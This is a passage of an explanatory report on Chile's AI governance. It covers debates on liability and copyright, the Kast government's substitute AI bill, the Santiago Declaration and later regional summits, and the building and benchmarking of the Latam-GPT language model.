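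That last criticism is hard to reconcile with the 2024 text, which let victims sue if they could show fault. The paper itself argues that Chile should keep fault as the basic rule. It proposes a "safe harbour", in which a company that certifies its compliance with an international technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would be presumed to have acted with due care. If its system then hurt someone, a court would decide on compensation based on the technical evidence. This would give companies more certainty and a reason to follow good engineering practice, but a victim would have to overcome the presumption in court. The paper also describes digital harms that are tiny for each person and spread over thousands of people, so hardly anyone has a reason to sue. Civil courts are poorly placed to deal with such cases unless people can sue collectively, as consumers already can.

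Their proposal for government is more convincing. Ministries already use AI to allocate benefits, and it is harder to hold the state liable than a company. The proposal would require public bodies to register their systems and have them audited before spending money on them, and to keep the audits available to anyone affected. People would also have a right to a clear explanation of a decision about them, without having to understand every technical detail.

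### Copyright

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. That year, his government put a copyright exception for data analysis into its main economic bill, as a new article 71T of the copyright law. The wording was almost the same as in Etcheverry's bill. The science and finance ministries defended the exception as an update to Chilean law in response to AI.

Deputies rejected the economic bill's copyright article on 20 May 2026, by 104 votes to 43 with 7 abstentions. EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society, describes this as the defeat of the whole bill. But Bloomberg Government's *Chile’s Kast Scores Win as Lower House Backs Economic Bill* (2026) reported that the Chamber backed the bill in principle that day and approved most of its roughly 40 proposals one by one, so the lost vote must have been on the article. In July the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised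 a third version of the article. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether it belonged in an economic reform.

### Lincolao's new approach

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, decided to replace the AI bill's text. In T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (30 August 2026), she called Boric's bill "incongruente" (incongruent) and objected to its European focus on preventing risks and banning uses. She preferred the approaches of the United States and Singapore, which she associated with investment and innovation. The government expected to file a substitute amendment within days but took more than three months to do so.

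Singapore is an unusual model for a framework law because it has none for AI. It relies on rules for sectors such as finance, on data protection law and on voluntary guidance. Japan's 2025 AI law, as Amunátegui and colleagues describe it, is closer to what Lincolao had in mind. It sets basic principles, divides responsibility for governing AI and has no risk categories.

In October, Lincolao told Cooperativa that she wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels", and that a country that only observes is a passenger. She also called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. In an interview with Gómez, *Ximena Lincolao* (2026), she accepted that AI would increase unemployment and put her hopes in training. She wanted to change the tone of the debate because "fear paralyses". Etcheverry had also warned against fear in 2023, but wanted more study before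 legislating.

The plan met resistance from experts, who told Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, that the government had to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, the columnist Gandolfi (2026) wrote that the debate should be about which rules would both protect people and help Chile develop its own AI, rather than a contest between those who wanted to speed up the technology and those who wanted to restrict it.

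Some of the strongest doubts came from inside the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages the government's bills had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the draft. One problem was a plan to let technology firms deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits at once (100% accelerated depreciation), which would reduce tax revenue in the short term.

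The Senate's science committee had been waiting for the amendment. When it did not arrive, the committee voted on the existing bill in early November and unanimously approved it in general, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). The vote cleared the bill for the Senate floor, but it showed only that the senators wanted a law on AI, and they could still change any part of the bill. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the government filed its substitute that day.

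### How the two texts compare

The filed amendment proposes a framework law that would allow people to develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) reported that the proposal focuses strongly on the state and leaves penalties to other laws. Lincolao said that it "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

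| Issue | Etcheverry's bill, May 2024 | Substitute amendment, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, with stricter rules for greater risks | None, according to Lincolao's October plan |
| Prior authorisation | None | None |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to 20,000 UTM | Left to sectoral and general laws |
| The state's use of AI | Same categories as companies, with a wide exception for police | A main focus of the law |
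| Copyright | Broad exception for data analysis | Left for debate |

The amendment offers nothing new on prior authorisation. Etcheverry's bill never required it, because companies would have classified their own systems. The deputies' bill of 2023 did require it, but Congress had set that procedure aside by working from the government's text. The amendment might still matter here if its wording stops regulators from adding an approval step later.

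The main difference between Etcheverry's bill and the substitute is in penalties. Under her bill, the data protection agency could fine the supplier of a high-risk hiring tool for poor documentation or a lack of human supervision, even without proof that the tool had harmed anyone. Under the substitute, an authority could impose a penalty only if it found a breach of another law, such as the data protection or anti-discrimination law. This would avoid duplicate rules, but Congress would have to amend those laws before anyone could be penalized for a harmful practice they don't cover.

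The substitute has much in common with the Universidad Católica proposals of a year earlier. Amunátegui and colleagues had recommended dropping the risk categories and the bill's own sanctions, relying on sectoral law and paying special attention to the state's use of AI. But they opposed framework laws, and warned that general principles add little in a legal dispute unless the law specifies how to apply them. Lincolao's text is open to the same criticism, particularly if its duties for public bodies are vague. Specific duties could improve on the ministry's existing guidance to public services.

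Etcheverry does not appear to have commented publicly on the substitute. She criticized Lincolao in November 2026 over the ministry's agreement with OpenAI. After she left Boric's ministry, it urged the next government in its handover report to keep the bill's protections for fundamental rights, whatever else changed.

### Status in December 2026

The AI bill is not yet law, and senators still have to decide whether to accept the substitute. In July 2026, the Chamber approved in general a separate bill on deepfakes, with 128 votes in favour. That bill recognises a "right to digital integrity" and places requirements on platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

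The government left tax incentives and the use of protected works for Congress to debate. If the Senate adopts the substitute, the bill will go back to the Chamber, where deputies will vote on a text very different from the one they passed in 2025. If they reject the Senate's changes, a joint committee will have to negotiate a compromise.

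## The Santiago Declaration, its follow-up and Latam-GPT

Etcheverry's ministry hosted the first summit of ministers and senior officials on the ethics of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean on 23 and 24 October 2023, about six months before she took the AI bill to Congress. UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank, organised it with her. The governments there adopted the Santiago Declaration.

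La Región Hoy reported 18 countries at the opening, while MinCiencia later counted 24 at the event. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) and InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) list the same 20 countries that adopted the declaration: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. Argentina adopted it a month before electing Javier Milei, whose government has since stayed out of a similar agreement.

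### What the declaration contains

Most of the principles in the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) come from the UNESCO Recommendation, according to its footnotes. Under these principles, AI should be safe, fair and proportionate. It should respect privacy and the environment and remain under human supervision, and the people responsible for it should be accountable.

The declaration is more distinctive on the region's place in the industry. Ministers called it urgent to build the particularities of Latin American and Caribbean cultures into AI for the region. They wanted the region's people to take part in research and development, not only to serve as "meros productores de datos en bruto" (mere producers of raw data) or as labellers whose work adds little value. They based this passage on a statement AI researchers had issued in Montevideo that March. The declaration also calls for more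 representative training data, shared computing capacity and home-grown technology, but it has nothing specific on languages.

The governments were more cautious about regulation. They agreed to start analysing whether they needed new laws, and said the analysis should seek a balance. The declaration names only one side of that balance, preventing harm through rules that apply in advance. The other side is presumably promoting innovation, which is the subject of the next sentence.

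The declaration requires very little. Each country promised to name a contact person and to take UNESCO's principles and assessment tools into account. The governments set up a working group "con miras a" (with a view to) an intergovernmental AI council for the region, elected Chile to lead it and asked Chile to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. They set no budget, no deadline for the council and no penalty for ignoring the declaration. CEDIA's *Regional Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry on the event, classes the declaration as "politically-binding", so a government that ignored it risked embarrassment at most.

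### Etcheverry's argument for a common voice

At the opening, Etcheverry said the main aim was to create a body that would give the region "una voz común" (a common voice) on AI. According to InvestChile, she wanted Latin America to act as a bloc in global discussions, so that it would benefit from AI and take part in decisions about it. On an official visit to Paris in 2023, she told the French research institute Inria that France and Chile had very similar approaches to the debate on AI, Mediabanco reported.

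Her recorded remarks on the subject are short and mostly come from press releases. The declaration makes the argument more fully: developing countries have been absent or badly represented when governments discuss technology, although AI affects their jobs, privacy and democracies too. Countries that don't build the most advanced systems therefore have a stake in how others build them. A small country is easy to ignore, so the region should negotiate together.

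The argument is a good reason to want influence, but it doesn't include a way to get it. Governments without large AI companies can vote in the United Nations, agree common technical standards or set conditions for selling in their markets. Setting market conditions is probably the strongest option, since the region has more than 600 million people. But countries would have to pass compatible laws, and in Santiago they had agreed only to study the question.

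A common voice also depends on governments continuing to agree. In November 2026, Ibero-American ministers launched an AI alliance in Madrid to strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay, which had adopted the Santiago Declaration, dissociated themselves from the alliance, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).

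### Three more declarations

Ministers met three more times in the following three years.

| Meeting | Countries | Main result | Lead of the working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | 20 | Working group to prepare a council | Chile |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17 | Promises to exchange knowledge and coordinate positions | Chile |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | 15 | First roadmap, with 11 products | Uruguay |
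| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | Second roadmap, for 2026–2027 | Dominican Republic |

Colombia hosted the Cartagena meeting, which was separate from the UNESCO summits. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) deals with AI industries, education and governance, and nearly all its commitments are to "promote" or "encourage" something. It fills the gap on languages with a promise to share good practice in building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese. Ministers also wanted to influence the Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations was due to adopt the following month. Cuba entered a reservation to a paragraph thanking international organisations, because some of them did not represent every country in the region.

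The Montevideo summit produced something closer to a work plan, the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética para América Latina* (2024). It has five lines of action: regulation, skills and work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. Its 11 products include a method for drafting AI rules, workshops for political leaders, a study of racism and discrimination in policing applications, and another on the region's demand for high-performance computing. Most were due within 12 months. UNESCO and CAF would provide technical and financial support, and the working group would check progress every six months.

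These were useful for governments with few specialists to share, but almost all were studies, guides or training, and none required a country to change its laws. In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), ministers stressed each country's power to set its own policies. They also made the working group permanent, moved its leadership from Chile to Uruguay and decided to hold a summit every year.

Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) announced the third summit for 2 and 3 October 2025. The organisers postponed it to early 2026, which MinCiencia said was to secure more senior political attendance, and eventually held it on 25 and 26 June 2026.

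It is hard to tell how much of the first roadmap the countries had completed by then. The OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) credits it with progress on "regional instruments" but does not list the finished products. MinCiencia wrote in its handover report that a feasibility study with CAF and the Dominican Republic for a regional network of computing centres was still under way. As with Chile's own action plan, the governments had promised regular checks, but there is no public count of results.

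The second roadmap keeps the five lines of action and the 12-month horizon. It adds a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation, an open course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. The Dominican Republic took over the working group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Most of this work is not due until mid-2027.

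The intergovernmental council does not appear to exist. Neither the Cartagena nor the Montevideo declaration mentions it, and ministers meeting in Santo Domingo made the working group the permanent coordinating body. The group can do some of what a council would have done, such as tracking the roadmap, but it depends on contact people in each government and on two outside organisations for support.

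### Criticism of the process

The declarations have no funding of their own and no legal force, which is the simplest objection to them. Their supporters point to what governments do afterwards. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026) that the number of documents matters less than how many countries turn the commitments into public policies. This test is fair but hard to apply. Chile, for example, updated its policy and wrote a bill after the first summit, but it had started work on both subjects before October 2023.

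Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net that regional agreements were fundamental but regretted that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the Santo Domingo text. In Montevideo, ministers had described the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "soberanía digital" (digital sovereignty). Luciana Benotti, a language-model specialist in Argentina, doubted that anyone yet knew how to stop generative AI from producing false information, the problem the new specialist group will work on. She also wanted regional coordination on AI's effects on workers. Globethics (2026) was more positive, counting the region's ethical roadmap and declarations as part of a solid foundation.

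### Latam-GPT's origins and purpose

Etcheverry's ministry also backed an attempt to build the kind of technology the declaration called for, a language model for Latin America that CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, had proposed in 2023. In April 2025 the ministry signed an agreement with CENIA and CAF under which CAF would provide US$250,000.

Few of Etcheverry's own comments on Latam-GPT are on record, but the ministry supported the project because it thought that models trained mainly on English text handled Latin American dialects, laws and institutions badly, and that the region depended too much on foreign suppliers. It also wanted public bodies to use the model in their services. At the launch, President Boric called it "strategic and urgent" for the region to play a role in AI, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). He also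 compared the amount of information available on European and Latin American history.

There is some evidence for the problem the ministry described. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested general models in Spanish on cultural questions about Latin America and about Spain. GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.5 on the questions about Latin America and 88.0 on those about Spain. The gap was smaller for Mistral-large, a bigger model with no special regional training, which scored 85.4 and 87.6.

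### How CENIA built it

CENIA built Latam-GPT from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rather than training a model from scratch. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. MinCiencia's handover report lists the base model as Llama 3.3, but the official model card lists it as 3.1. A copy of the card is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The team then trained the model in two stages. In the first, called continued pretraining, the model learned to predict text from a regional collection of about 297 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the second, it learned from examples of instructions and good answers. CENIA also opened a chat platform, Copuchat, to collect conversations from consenting users for this kind of training.

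CENIA processed about 4.5 trillion tokens of raw material, much more than the final collection contained. It removed duplicates, prohibited content and poor-quality text, and sorted the rest by language, subject and country. Spanish accounted for 46.9% of the computing, English for 28.5%, Portuguese for 22.1%, and computer code for most of the remainder. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian textbooks among the sources. In Chile, the ministry wrote to public bodies for permission to copy their websites, and many agreed, including the education and health ministries.

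CENIA also used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It is therefore uncertain how much of the final collection came with the owners' permission, although some descriptions of the project suggest that all of it did. CENIA promised a data catalogue that could settle the question, but had not published it when it released the model.

Latam-GPT officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English, although the national policy gave priority to models trained in indigenous languages. MinCiencia lists indigenous peoples among the subjects with relatively little data.

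The project was cheap by industry standards. Beeble, a company blog, puts the budget at about US$550,000, from CENIA and CAF. The budget could be this small because Meta had already done most of the training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as CENIA added.

The same choice limits the claim to sovereignty. Latam-GPT began as a model from Meta, an American company, and remains under Meta's licence. Its early training ran on Amazon's cloud. The data work and training skills are regional, and CENIA plans to move later training to a centre with 96 advanced AI chips at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. That would end the project's dependence on rented computing, but not on Meta's model or foreign chips.

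### Results against general models

Boric presented Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, but the public could not download the model until 1 June. It came without test results. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher, ran his own tests and published the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. He was not part of the project, though he had co-written a 2021 paper with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto.

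Araujo compared Latam-GPT with Meta's own instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B and with two newer models less than half its size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. All the tests were in Spanish. CENIA's team made the two tests of regional culture, CHOCLO and Trueque.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture, 104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
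| Trueque (regional culture, 500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

On CHOCLO, Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, which Araujo takes as evidence that regional data gave the model knowledge that newer models lack. But Llama beat Gemma by 6.3 points without any of CENIA's training, so most of the lead probably came from Meta's model, and about two points from the regional data. CHOCLO has more than 100,000 questions, so a two-point gain is unlikely to be chance. On Trueque, which has only 500 questions, the 2.6-point gain over Llama could easily be chance, and Gemma was far ahead.

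The losses elsewhere were larger. Latam-GPT scored almost 16 points below Llama on academic subjects and 10 points below it on mathematics. In an earlier post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo blamed "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. He later called this a hypothesis, because testing it properly would require the intermediate version of the model, from between the two training stages, which CENIA had not released.

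These results make it hard to recommend Latam-GPT over a newer general model for most tasks. It is also hard to run because its parameters alone need about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than a small municipality is likely to have. The model card advises against using it without additional controls in health, education or justice, which are among the public services the ministry hoped to improve.

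Araujo asks whether the region should train models or instead collect data that could improve any model. The second option looks better on his figures. A government could connect a collection of regional documents to whichever model is strongest that year, so that the model could look up facts missing from its training. Still, training a model gave Chilean engineers experience they could not have gained by collecting documents, and it gave more than 75 institutions a reason to contribute data. But the data will only have wider value if others can use it. CHOCLO and Trueque are public, while the model card gave no release date for the main training collection beyond "soon".

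The project's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, showed activity into the summer of 2026, including a report of a fault that made the model repeat one word in a loop. Before Boric left office, his ministry signed cooperation documents with the governments of countries including Brazil, Peru, Mexico and Costa Rica. It advised its successors to form a committee of partner countries and plan a second version of the model. It is unclear whether Kast's government will pay for the second version.
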